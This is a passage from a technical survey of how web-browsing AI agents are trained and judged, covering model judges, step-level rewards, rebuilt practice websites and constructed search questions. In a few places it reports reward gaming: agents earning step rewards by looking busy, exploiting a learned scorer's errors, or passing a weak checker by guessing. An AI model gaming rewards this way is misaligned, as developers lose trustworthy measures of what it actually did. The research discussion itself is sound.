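Abstaining accounts for some of the improvement, but the judge was also more accurate on the attempts it decided. When it had only recordings of WebArena attempts, it was 82.7% accurate, barely better than the best competing judge's 81.3%. It couldn't resolve 23% of the recordings, and for those it used a single-call judge's verdict instead.

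A judge that acts can also damage the evidence, for instance by emptying the cart it should inspect. VeriCUA permits only a fixed list of read-only commands and compares the relevant stored data before and after. This is practical on a phone emulator or a self-hosted website. On a live site, the judge lacks this access and may not be able to see an order without the user's login. Neither research group tested its acting judge on live websites, so the gains there could be smaller.

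### Can an AI design the judge?

Rosset and colleagues also tested how much of their work an AI system could do. The human expert had spent about three weeks on the Universal Verifier, which has roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. The researchers deleted the prompts and gave the code to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave it the general design principles and told it to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate. A second agent checked that Claude Code didn't copy test examples into the prompts.

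Kappa levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality, although those rounded figures give closer to 80%.

The AI agent mostly made small changes, such as adjusting a threshold or rewording a rule after a particular error, while the expert looked for what several errors had in common. For example, after seeing the verifier reject many attempts over trivial points, the expert told it to separate minor faults from critical ones, and its agreement with people rose sharply.

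When the AI agent started from the expert's finished version instead, it improved that version. Its most useful change was to show the model the rubric score before the final verdict. If the score was 95% or higher, the model had to name a specific critical fault to reject the attempt. The improvement is hard to measure, however, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the researchers reran identical prompts.

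The expert and the AI agent measured their progress on the same 140 human-labeled attempts. Without those labels, neither could have told whether a change made the judge better or only stricter.

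## Scoring single steps and partial progress

A judge that returns only success or failure does not solve the credit assignment problem, because a 20-step attempt that goes wrong at step 19 gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at step 1. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks and reported that 38.71% of labels conflicted. For example, clicking "sort" on the same page could be labeled right in an attempt that later succeeded and wrong in one that later failed.

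Process rewards score single steps or partial progress. People could assign these scores, but Chen and colleagues note that labelling every step often costs more than ten times as much as labelling whole attempts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce the scores automatically.

### A checklist for each task

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained small models to write a checklist from the instruction and score every action against it. For the cable task, the checklist might be to find white USB-C cables, limit them to four stars or more, identify the cheapest and put it in the cart. The model reads the checklist, the current page and a proposed action. It then writes a short comment and marks each of the $L$ items "yes", "in progress" or "no". The score uses the probabilities the model gives to those marks:

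$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\right].$$

If the model assigns probability 1 to the first of the four items being done, the second being in progress and the other two being neither, the action scores (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. Kim and colleagues average the score over five sampled comments.

The model can score new tasks without human help, but training it took a lot of human work. After three hours of instruction, annotators each took three or four websites and wrote 20 tasks per site. For each task, they recorded a demonstration and wrote a program to check it. Reviewers discarded 15% of the material, leaving 851 tasks on 50 sites. GPT-4o wrote checklists based on the demonstrations, then wrote more for other instructions, bringing the total to about 3,600.

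The model also needed examples of bad actions. Several language models proposed alternatives to each human action, and a set of rules removed those that might work equally well, such as clicking a search box before typing in it. This left 30,960 rejected actions to compare with 9,473 human ones.

### Testing the step scores

Kim and colleagues also built a test set, WebRewardBench, from 776 steps in 220 Mind2Web and WebArena tasks. At each step, the scorer ranks one human action against four rejected ones. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the human action comes first. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks where the human action comes first at every step. Random ranking would give a step accuracy of 20% and a mean reciprocal rank of about 46%.

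On the WebArena part, the results in per cent were:

| Scorer | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.2 | 37.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o with checklist | 69.7 | 53.6 | 15.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 91.1 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 97.8 | 95.7 | 85.0 |

This part has only 20 tasks, so 85% is 17 tasks and 15% is three. The scorers also received a reference checklist. When the larger Web-Shepherd model wrote its own checklist, it still got 16 of the 20 tasks entirely right. Its trajectory accuracy with the reference checklist was lower, 51.3%, on Mind2Web sites that the benchmark reserves for testing.

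The test probably makes Web-Shepherd look better than it is. The correct action always comes from a person and the wrong ones from language models, some of which also supplied the bad examples for training. A scorer could do well partly by learning what those models' actions look like.

### Distances in a tree of attempts

TGPO needs no checklist. An agent attempts the same task several times, and software merges the attempts into a tree. Two pages count as the same state if their addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken equivalent actions since the address last changed. The software then scores progress by counting steps in the tree:

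$$R_{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{L_{\min}}{d(s_0 \to s_t) + \min d(s_t \to s_{\text{goal}})}.$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the smallest number of actions that could complete the task. The denominator is the number of actions taken so far plus the fewest still needed.

The cable task takes six actions. An agent that searches, applies the rating filter, opens the wrong cable and goes back has taken four actions and needs four more, so it scores 6/(4 + 4) = 0.75. An agent that wastes no steps scores 1 from the first action to the last. The formula therefore measures how direct the route is, not how close the agent is to finishing.

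The full reward multiplies this score by a number between 2 and 5. It adds a point if the action has its expected effect and another if the command is correctly formatted, and subtracts a point if the agent returns to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues then train the agent to prefer the higher-scoring of two actions from the same state, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely. The method removes the need to label steps, but it still needs a way to determine which attempts reached the goal.

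Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B on Online-Mind2Web from 26.8% to 38.4% and shortened its average attempt from 12.8 steps to 10.7. On 50 shopping tasks from the Chinese site Taobao, ordinary imitation raised a larger Qwen model from 36.7% to 70.3%, and further training brought it to 78.6%. Chen and colleagues don't describe separate training tasks for either test, so some of the improvement may come from training on the test tasks.

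### Rules for single actions

*OpAgent* scores single actions mostly with fixed rules, applied in this order:

1. If the browser couldn't execute the action, the agent gets a penalty.
2. If the page address changed, the score is 0.
3. If the action landed on a working button, link or field, the score is 0.
4. If the screen stayed exactly the same, the agent gets a penalty.
5. In the remaining cases, a model compares the screenshots from before and after. The score is 0 if it sees progress, and otherwise the agent gets a penalty.

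The penalty is tiny, for example 0.001, and no action earns a positive score. Opening the black cable changes the address, so it scores the same as opening the white one. The rules can discourage clicks on empty space, but they mostly can't distinguish a good choice from a bad one. That is left to WebJudge, which scores the whole attempt.

Training with both rewards raised the score of OpAgent's single model on WebArena from 27.4% to 38.1%. The model practised on the benchmark's own instructions, though without the answers. The researchers didn't train a version without the step rules, so the contribution of those rules is unknown.

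### Counting requirements

In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) score progress by the share of a task's requirements that the agent has satisfied. A request for a hotel in Paris from 2 to 3 August has three requirements: the city, the arrival date and the departure date. A model reads the page and checks each one. An agent that sets the right city and arrival date but the wrong departure date scores 2/3.

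Scoring partial progress makes some failed attempts usable for training. Software finds the step at which the agent first satisfied the most requirements and discards everything after it. If the agent stopped too early, the researchers use hindsight relabelling, which rewrites the instruction to match what the agent did. In one example, an agent searched for a hotel in New Orleans on the right date but didn't set the number of guests or select a hotel. The new instruction asks only for a search for New Orleans hotels on that date.

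Llama models made 150,000 attempts, which yielded about 16,000 complete successes but 65,000 usable beginnings, with 300,000 steps in all. Two judge models had to agree before an example entered the training set.

Logeswaran and colleagues then trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on BookingArena, a new benchmark with 120 tasks on 20 live booking sites. The easy tasks average about four requirements and the hard ones about seven. The results in per cent were:

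| Agent | Tasks completed | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use (2024 version) | 16.8 | 48.7 |
| Browser Use | 18.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the larger teacher | 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Student, complete successes only | 25.0 | 55.0 |
| UI-TARS | 26.7 | 53.6 |
| Student, all attempts | 29.4 | 57.2 |
| Student, partial successes | 29.9 | 60.2 |
| OpenAI's Operator (2025 version) | 33.0 | 68.7 |

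Training on partial successes led to about six more completed tasks than training only on complete successes. But training on every attempt, including failures, worked almost as well, so much of the benefit probably came from having more data. Selection made more difference to the share of requirements satisfied, which is also the measure the researchers selected the data by.

The requirement scores help explain the failures. The student got the location right in 79% of the tasks that specified one but the number of guests in only 25%. Operator often chose a date one day off, so it failed the whole task but missed only one requirement. The judge did worse when it was shown the agent's actions. If the agent had typed "New York" into a field, the judge often counted the text as accepted.

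Every requirement counts equally, so a hotel in the wrong city on the right dates scores 2/3 even though nobody would want it. Microsoft's Universal Verifier can weight its criteria differently, but a model still has to choose the weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tracks the underlying state of ten self-hosted websites instead of relying on a judge. A coding agent built the websites, with human review.

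### Busy agents and valid detours

Step scores can reward an agent for looking busy. Suppose an agent has satisfied half the requirements and earns 0.5 for every step it spends in that position. Ten pointless clicks would then earn it 5 points. Paying only for changes in progress removes this incentive. If $\Phi_t$ is the progress after step $t$, the rewards for an attempt with $T$ steps add up to

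$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0,$$

so extra steps earn nothing unless they bring the agent closer to the goal. *ViStep-RL* (2026) compared the two rewards when training a small model that works from images. Paying for changes in progress led to success on 25.8% of 500 tasks, compared with 22.6% when the agent was paid for its current progress at every step.

The opposite risk is penalizing a sensible detour. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that steps on the web are rarely just right or wrong, because an agent can undo a bad click with the back button. Opening a product page to check a rating can be useful even if the agent returns to the results. TGPO would subtract a point for the return, although going back could still outscore the other actions available on that page. Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the information the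 agent needed. It also invented checklist items, such as using a filter the site didn't have.

Kim and colleagues try to allow for different ways of completing a task by keeping checklist items broad, so that several filters count as one item. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model to score actions after the attempt is over. The model divides the attempt into the sub-goals the agent actually pursued, then scores each action based on what happened next.

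Models are poor at finding the mistakes in an attempt, even when they can read all of it. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 5,634 steps in 278 attempts, of which about 500 were errors. Their trained judge found 33.1% of the errors, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were errors. Shang and colleagues' method found 57.0% of the errors, but 69% of the steps it flagged were not errors. Wan and colleagues chose attempts that were hard to judge, so these rates are worse than on typical attempts. Still, the task is more realistic than WebRewardBench, where one of the five actions is guaranteed to be good. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a learned step scorer can also be biased, and that an agent may learn to exploit its errors.

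### Choosing better actions or training a better agent

Step scores have helped agents choose actions at run time. Kim and colleagues had an agent propose five actions at each step and execute the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, this raised a GPT-4o-mini agent from 39 successes to 57 and a GPT-4o agent from 52 to 65. With a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, choosing among its actions, the GPT-4o agent fell from 52 successes to 44.

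Scoring steps is especially useful when an agent can't undo an action. An agent booking a non-refundable plane ticket, for example, can't buy several and then have a judge pick the best purchase.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent return to earlier pages and try other high-scoring actions. In a test on 155 tasks, adding this search alone reduced successes from 85 to 80. Successes rose to 93 only after the researchers added rules for choosing among actions, handling irreversible ones and checking that the agent could safely go back.

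None of this changes the agent itself, so the benefit disappears if the developer removes the scorer. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd to future work. They also didn't test training an agent on the better attempts the scorer helps produce, which is another option for developers.

TGPO provides the most direct evidence from websites that step scores improve training. With the same training method, Qwen3-14B reached 27.1% on Online-Mind2Web when trained on labels for whole attempts and 34.4% when trained on step labels from the tree. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which step and outcome rewards together consistently beat outcome rewards alone, including for agents that use graphical interfaces. But for search agents, *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) cautions that without controlled comparisons, such gains may come from other differences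 between the experiments.

Wan and colleagues ran a more controlled test on presentation software. Their agent succeeded on 33.6% of test tasks when trained with a graded score for the whole attempt, and on 38.8% when they added the average of the attempt's step scores. A plain pass or fail from the same judge gave 35.9%, about three points less than with the step scores, but repeated runs typically varied by about two points. The average gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so it helps rank attempts but doesn't show which step was bad. Giving each step its own score brought no consistent improvement.

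Shang and colleagues did see a gain from scoring each step separately. Their agent averaged 43.4% on tasks in the Chrome browser, compared with 37.0% when trained on outcomes alone. Across Chrome and two office programs, it averaged 34.5% compared with 30.4%, a difference of about six tasks out of 140. More than half of those tasks were also used in training, and the overall scores had a standard deviation of more than five points across three tests of the same trained model.

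## Practice websites and questions whose answers are known in advance

Judges and step scorers must infer from a recording whether the agent did the right thing, and they are often wrong. Another approach is to build tasks so that a program can check whether the agent completed them. Some researchers rebuild websites along with their databases, so that a checker can look up the right answer or see what the agent changed. Others start from facts they already know and build search questions around them.

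### Rebuilding a site and its database

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, present a system called VeriEnv. It gives screenshots of a real website to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The process has six steps:

1. The coding agent writes the pages, the server behind them and a database filled with realistic records.
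2. It writes a Python interface to the site, so that other programs can search the listings or read an account without using the browser.
3. It writes scripts that start the site and reset the database.
4. It opens the site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, files bug reports and fixes the bugs.
5. A model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a validation program that uses the interface.
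6. Software runs each validation program, and the output becomes the expected answer.

In one task, the agent must find the name and price of the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio, using only the browser. The validation program sorts the listings by price and returns the first one. The checker tests whether the agent's answer contains that name and price.

Unlike a world model, which predicts the next page, a rebuilt site runs real code, so an item added to the cart stays there. The agent can also practise deleting things and logging in without affecting anyone. Building a site and its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60, compared with about $20,000 for a commercial copy.

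### The checker for the cable task

On a rebuilt version of our example shop, the checker could start with this query:

```
SELECT id, price FROM products
WHERE type = 'USB-C cable' AND colour = 'white' AND rating >= 4.0
ORDER BY price
```

The first row gives the lowest qualifying price. The checker then reads the cart as it was after the reset and as it is now. The attempt passes if the agent removed nothing and added exactly one item, and that item is on the list and has the lowest price. Because the checker compares prices instead of product numbers, if two cables tie for the lowest price, either will pass.

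### How often the sites and checkers are wrong

Four graduate students tested a sample of about 30 VeriEnv tasks, with two students on each task. They could carry out 90% of the tasks, but only 76% of the tasks' checkers were right about whether the task was done. With so few tasks, the true share of correct checkers could plausibly be between 59% and 88%. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time.

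Most of the checker errors came from resets that filled the database with different random records, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. The Columbus task may be an example, because Chae and colleagues give Reed-Hill Apartments as its answer in one place and The Charles at Bexley in another. They report that rerunning the validation program detects and fixes these errors. The cable checker above avoids the problem because it looks up the lowest price after each attempt.

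An outdated answer mostly causes false negatives, because an agent that reports the current value from the page is marked wrong. False positives are more likely when the checker tests too little. In one VeriEnv task on a copy of Best Buy's site, the agent must sign in, save two products and report how many items it has saved. The checker only tests whether the answer is "2", so an agent could pass by guessing, without saving anything.

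Of 136 candidate sites, 39 failed, often because the coding agent hadn't written a working startup script or the site yielded no usable tasks. That left 97 for training. If the failed builds cost as much as the others, the total comes to about $5 per usable site.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that their 500 generated sites, in areas such as shopping and banking, had an average of 12.4 defects each before repair, including dead links, missing buttons and prices that differed between pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Fixed rules that tested links and database fields raised this to 53.2%. Adding model-based checks and targeted repairs raised it to 94.8%, and people's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

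The researchers also trained a very small agent, with under 10 million parameters, on the repaired sites. It succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it hadn't seen. When they left out the check for impossible tasks, its success rate fell to 38.5%.

Human reviewers find faults that coding agents miss. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 rebuilt sites that 57 volunteers made with coding agents over about five months. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. Each site then went through two or three rounds of review at one to two hours per round, or roughly 300 to 900 hours of human work for all 153 sites. The reviewers also wrote the checkers, so the project reduced the human work per site but didn't eliminate it.

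### Designing a site around its tasks

A practice site can be invented rather than copied from a real one. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of a real page whose style the new site will imitate. A model writes eight to ten tasks and works out which records and functions they need. It then generates data that makes the tasks possible. For example, if a task is to find a product under $50, the catalogue has to contain one.

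The system also writes tests for each task and corrects the site's code until the tests pass, for up to eight rounds. After that, 1.5% of the sites still failed. Each site costs about $1.93. The tests cover only what the tasks need, so an agent that leaves the expected route may still find broken features.

The checkers give partial credit. If the task is to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter, for example, the agent earns 0.35 for submitting a valid address with the weekly specials selected, 0.30 if the site stores a matching record, and 0.35 if the confirmation appears. Human reviewers approved 95 of 100 sampled tasks and their checkers. This is a better result than VeriEnv's, although the two groups of reviewers may not have been equally strict.

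Partial credit matters because the agent Zhang and colleagues trained, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed only 7.4% of the generated tasks at first. They had it attempt 4,000 tasks four times each. Training requires tasks whose attempts receive different scores. Only 174 tasks met this requirement with pass-or-fail scores, compared with 767 with partial credit. They didn't compare agents trained with the two kinds of score, so it is unclear how much the extra tasks helped.

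### Reproducible pages with a model as judge

Practice sites can be built without a checker. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) made thousands of practice environments but scored the attempts with GPT-4o.

Some of the environments replay recordings of real websites. Software stores the browser's requests and the site's responses during a visit, then returns those responses during training, with the internet disconnected. Many requests contain a timestamp or session code that changes on every visit, so a new request wouldn't match the stored one. The system compares two visits and writes rules to ignore the parts that change. It keeps only recordings in which an agent can still complete the task offline, and 15,600 environments met this requirement.

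A replay looks exactly like the real site but can return only what was recorded. If nobody opened a product's page during the recording, an agent that clicks on that product may get nothing. Replays also work poorly for tasks that change what the site stores, such as adding an item to a cart.

For those tasks, Kar and colleagues had Claude Code write about 2,800 sites that keep such changes in the browser's own storage. They gave it a different skill, type of business and visual style for each site because the sites otherwise looked too much alike. The training set has 44,227 tasks on 2,560 of these sites. The sites respond in 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for ordinary browsing, which made training 30–40% faster overall.

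The GPT-4o judge matched human judgments on 88% of attempts, but Kar and colleagues report neither the number of attempts nor the false positive rate. They used a model as the judge because many web tasks have no single answer that a program could check. The judge receives criteria written for each task, which probably makes judging easier. It can also mark an attempt as a website failure, and training ignores that attempt instead of penalising the agent for a page that didn't load.

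### Does the practice help on live websites?

All four kinds of practice site improved agents on Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks run on live websites. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Practice sites | Agent | Reward during training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | Generated checkers | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| VeriEnv | Llama 3.2 3B | Generated checkers | 11.4 | 24.5 |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Generated checkers, partial credit | 23.0 | 28.7 |
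| Weblica | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4o judge | 28.6 | 39.2 |
| WebHarbor | OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | GPT-4.1 judge | 47.0 | 70.4 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different judges and dropped different blocked tasks. The two highest final scores came from agents trained with a model judge, so the table doesn't show that computed rewards work better. WebHarbor has its own checkers, but its developers used them only for testing. They kept the GPT-4.1 reward to compare their agent with OpenWebRL-4B, which had trained on live sites.

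VeriEnv is the strictest test of unfamiliar websites because Chae and colleagues excluded sites that appear in the benchmarks' test sets. They fine-tuned the models only on attempts that passed the checkers, a method called rejection fine-tuning. On 220 live tasks, training added 16 successes for Qwen and 29 for Llama. Almost all of Qwen's gain came from tasks of medium difficulty, and its successes on hard tasks fell from five to three. On WebArena-Lite, training raised Qwen's score from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama's from 3.0% to 12.7%.

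Training Llama on ADP, a collection of published agent datasets, worked about as well as VeriEnv, with 53 successes on the live tasks compared with 54. Chae and colleagues attribute ADP's result to its overlap with the test, since it includes Mind2Web. Training Qwen on ADP lowered its score.

The quality of the practice sites seems to matter a lot. InfiniteWeb also trained its agent on 600 tasks from sites that Claude Code had built without the InfiniteWeb system. The agent's score on Online-Mind2Web rose only from 23.0% to 23.7%, whereas it reached 28.7% after the same number of tasks on InfiniteWeb's own sites. The Claude Code sites were smaller, averaging 4.9 pages rather than 12.6, and their functions were less complete.

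Only part of Weblica's gain came from reinforcement learning on the practice sites, because its agent first imitated 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model. Kar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added more than imitation did. They chose the skills for the generated sites by analysing attempts at Online-Mind2Web's tasks, which fitted the training to that benchmark, but scores also rose by about ten points or more on two other live benchmarks.

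*WebHarbor* offers the most direct comparison between rebuilt and live websites. Two agents started from the same model and learned with the same method and reward, one on 704 live sites and the other on WebHarbor's copies. Their success rates were:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on rebuilt sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebVoyager | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
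| WebArena (226 tasks) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The 3.4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web is weak evidence. The scores for the other agents come from an earlier paper, and live sites change. WebHarbor also includes copies of the websites in Online-Mind2Web, so its agent had practised on most of them, though on different tasks. WebVoyager is a better test because the developers kept all 15 of its sites out of training. Training on good copies seems to work about as well as training on live sites, and possibly better.

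Copies of websites have the clearest advantage over live sites on tasks that require logging in. About 32% of WebHarbor's tasks require logging in and 36% change something on the site, while InSTA and Fara mostly avoid such tasks. When the researchers turned off automatic login on WebArena, the WebHarbor agent completed 26.1% of the tasks, compared with 16.8% for the agent trained on live sites.

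Even carefully reviewed copies of websites seem easier than the originals. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's versions of the WebVoyager sites than on the live ones. Some of the difference comes from live pages that blocked the agents or had changed, but part of it may be because the copies are simpler. GPT-6 Astra already completes 86.7% of WebHarbor's test tasks, as judged by the checkers, so the strongest models probably have little left to learn from these sites.

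Checkers and judges also disagree on these sites. WebHarbor's trained agent completed 30.0% of the test tasks according to the checkers but 41.5% according to an agent acting as judge. The developers had already removed tasks on which the two often disagreed, so the difference is probably larger on unfiltered tasks. They acknowledge that the checkers may reject valid alternatives and the judge may miss subtle failures.

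### Questions built from a chain of facts

Some agents mainly search for information and read pages, without filling in forms or buying anything. For them, a known answer can replace the rebuilt website. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, construct questions from Wikipedia:

1. A model extracts facts about a person, place or thing from its Wikipedia page.
2. It picks other entries mentioned in those facts, extracts facts about them too, and repeats this to build a tree.
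3. It hides the links by replacing names with descriptions and exact dates with rough ones.
4. It selects clues that narrow down the possibilities but don't let a strong model, OpenAI's o3, find the entry with a shallow search.
5. It asks for one detail about the entry at the top of the tree.

In one question, the agent had to name the first team of a baseball pitcher who was born in the 1930s and once came third in his league in saves, with nearly twenty. The question describes his birthplace only as a Virginia county that Congress returned to the state in 1846 and that changed its name in 1920. The agent first had to identify the county, Arlington. Its next searches found pitchers from the wrong state or century, and the fifth search found Bill Dailey, born in 1935. The expected answer is the Cleveland Indians.

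The model o4-mini still compares the agent's answer with the stored one. This is much easier than judging a long recording, because the model only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing.

Hiding names and dates can leave a question with several correct answers. The researchers had o3 attempt each question several times and dropped those it never solved. This removes many impossible questions, but also those that are just too hard for o3. A question with two valid answers can remain if o3 gave the expected one at least once, and an agent that finds the other answer then scores 0.

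The remaining questions need long searches. In a sample of 800, o3 averaged 20.3 searches and page visits per question, compared with 9.5 on DeepDive and 5.4 on ASearcher, two similar collections.

Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate 14,000 successful attempts by o3. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,700 questions that the model could answer some of the time. The table compares the result with WebSailor-72B, a search agent five times as large that also learned from constructed questions. The scores are in per cent:

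| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | WebSailor-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 1.0 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 10.4 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 20.0 | 28.0 | 40.4 | 55.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 68.6 | 80.3 | 90.4 | 93.5 |

Most of the gain on BrowseComp came from reinforcement learning with known answers, but the model first had to learn by imitation. In a shorter run, a model that skipped imitation reached only 3.0%, compared with 10.0% for one that started with it. The method therefore needs no human demonstrations but depends on a strong teacher, o3, which scored 50.9% on BrowseComp.

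### Paying for facts found along the way

The researchers know which entries a question is built from, so they can also score partial progress. In one experiment, they gave failed attempts a bonus for finding those entries:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct,} \\ \lambda \times \text{share of the entries found} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that found both Arlington County and Dailey but answered "Minnesota Twins", another team Dailey played for, would score 0.9. A small model checked whether each entry appeared in what the agent had read.

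The bonus didn't help:

| Benchmark | No bonus | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

During training, the larger bonus raised the average reward by about 0.2, but the agent did not answer more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The bonus applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which search found the useful page. The questions may also have been easy enough for the agent to learn from the final answers alone.

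The second explanation fits how they chose the questions. They kept questions the model answered correctly in one to three of four attempts, so most batches already contained both successes and failures. InfiniteWeb's agent almost always failed, and partial credit gave it many more tasks to learn from. Partial credit is therefore probably most useful when complete successes are rare.

### Unnatural tasks and simplified searches

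People rarely ask questions like the one about Dailey in ordinary life. BrowseComp's questions are also deliberately hard to answer, so some of the agent's improvement on that benchmark could come from practising questions of that style. But the agent also improved on SimpleQA's short factual questions, which suggests that it learned to search better in general. Its scores rose on the Chinese benchmarks too, even though the training questions were all in English and based on Wikipedia.

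Tasks on rebuilt websites can be unnatural for a different reason. A program has to be able to check the answer. One VeriEnv task is to find the first five ingredients listed under the letter A on a recipe site. A person is more likely to want a good recipe for dinner, but no database query can determine whether the agent found one. As developers rely more on checkers, more of the training data consists of counts, names and prices.

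Simplifying the search tool can also limit what an agent learns. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent with a basic tool that searched only a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which contained the information needed to answer the questions. They trained another with a tool that searched the live web. When both used the live tool, the Wikipedia-trained agent scored 6.7% on BrowseComp and the web-trained agent scored 10.0%. The Wikipedia-trained agent also searched less, making 20 calls per question compared with 33.5.

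## Training signals that need no judge

Practice websites and constructed questions work because a program can check the agent's answer against a known one. Other methods need neither a known answer nor a judge's verdict. The agent can learn by seeing what its clicks do, or a developer can reward guesses that agree with each other. These signals make agents better at single steps, such as finding the right button, but they are weak evidence that an agent has completed a long task.

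### Trying the actions the expert didn't take

A recording of our cable task doesn't show what would have happened if the person had clicked the black cable. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta and Ohio State University, collect this missing information. At each page of an expert's trajectory, the agent proposes several other actions, and software carries them out and records the pages that follow.

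Let $o_i$ be a page in the expert's trajectory, $a_i$ the expert's action there, $a_i^j$ the agent's $j$-th alternative and $o_i^j$ the page it leads to. One way to use these records, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the resulting page. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(o_i^j \mid o_i, a_i^j),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the page that really appeared. The same model then learns to imitate the expert, so the prediction exercise is a warm-up for the agent and doesn't produce a separate simulator to practise in.

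The other way is self-reflection. The model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all the resulting pages, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action from the original page alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reflect}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid o_i).$$

In one WebArena task, the agent has to find a shop's three best-selling products in January 2023. The expert opens the "Reports" menu, while the alternatives include filtering the product list and going back to the dashboard. The model correctly explains that filtering won't show sales figures. But the dashboard has a "Bestsellers" tab, so going back might have been useful too. The prompt labels the expert's action and requires a justification for it, even when an alternative is just as good.

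Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments and with all three of the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, were:

| Environment | Imitation only | Predicting pages | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
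| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (overlap with the right answer) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |

Explanations helped most with travel plans, where the agent has to satisfy several constraints at once. The gains on WebArena-Lite were small in absolute terms. The 8B model went from 8 to 14 successes out of 165 tasks, and predicting pages raised a 70B Llama from 22 to 27.

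Seeing the resulting pages seems essential. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training it only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives raised the score to 53.1%, but that training soon became unstable and collapsed.

Early Experience reduces the number of demonstrations an agent needs but still requires some. It beat imitation learning on the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. For WebArena, Zhang and colleagues used 554 successful trajectories from agents on the public leaderboard. No person had to record these, but selecting them still required knowing which attempts had succeeded.

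The method also needs a website where the agent can experiment safely. The 554 trajectories contain 7,044 steps, so trying five alternatives at each step takes about 35,000 extra actions, and the agent has to return to the right page after each one. This is practical on a self-hosted site but not on a live shop, where one of those actions might place an order.

### Working out which click caused a change

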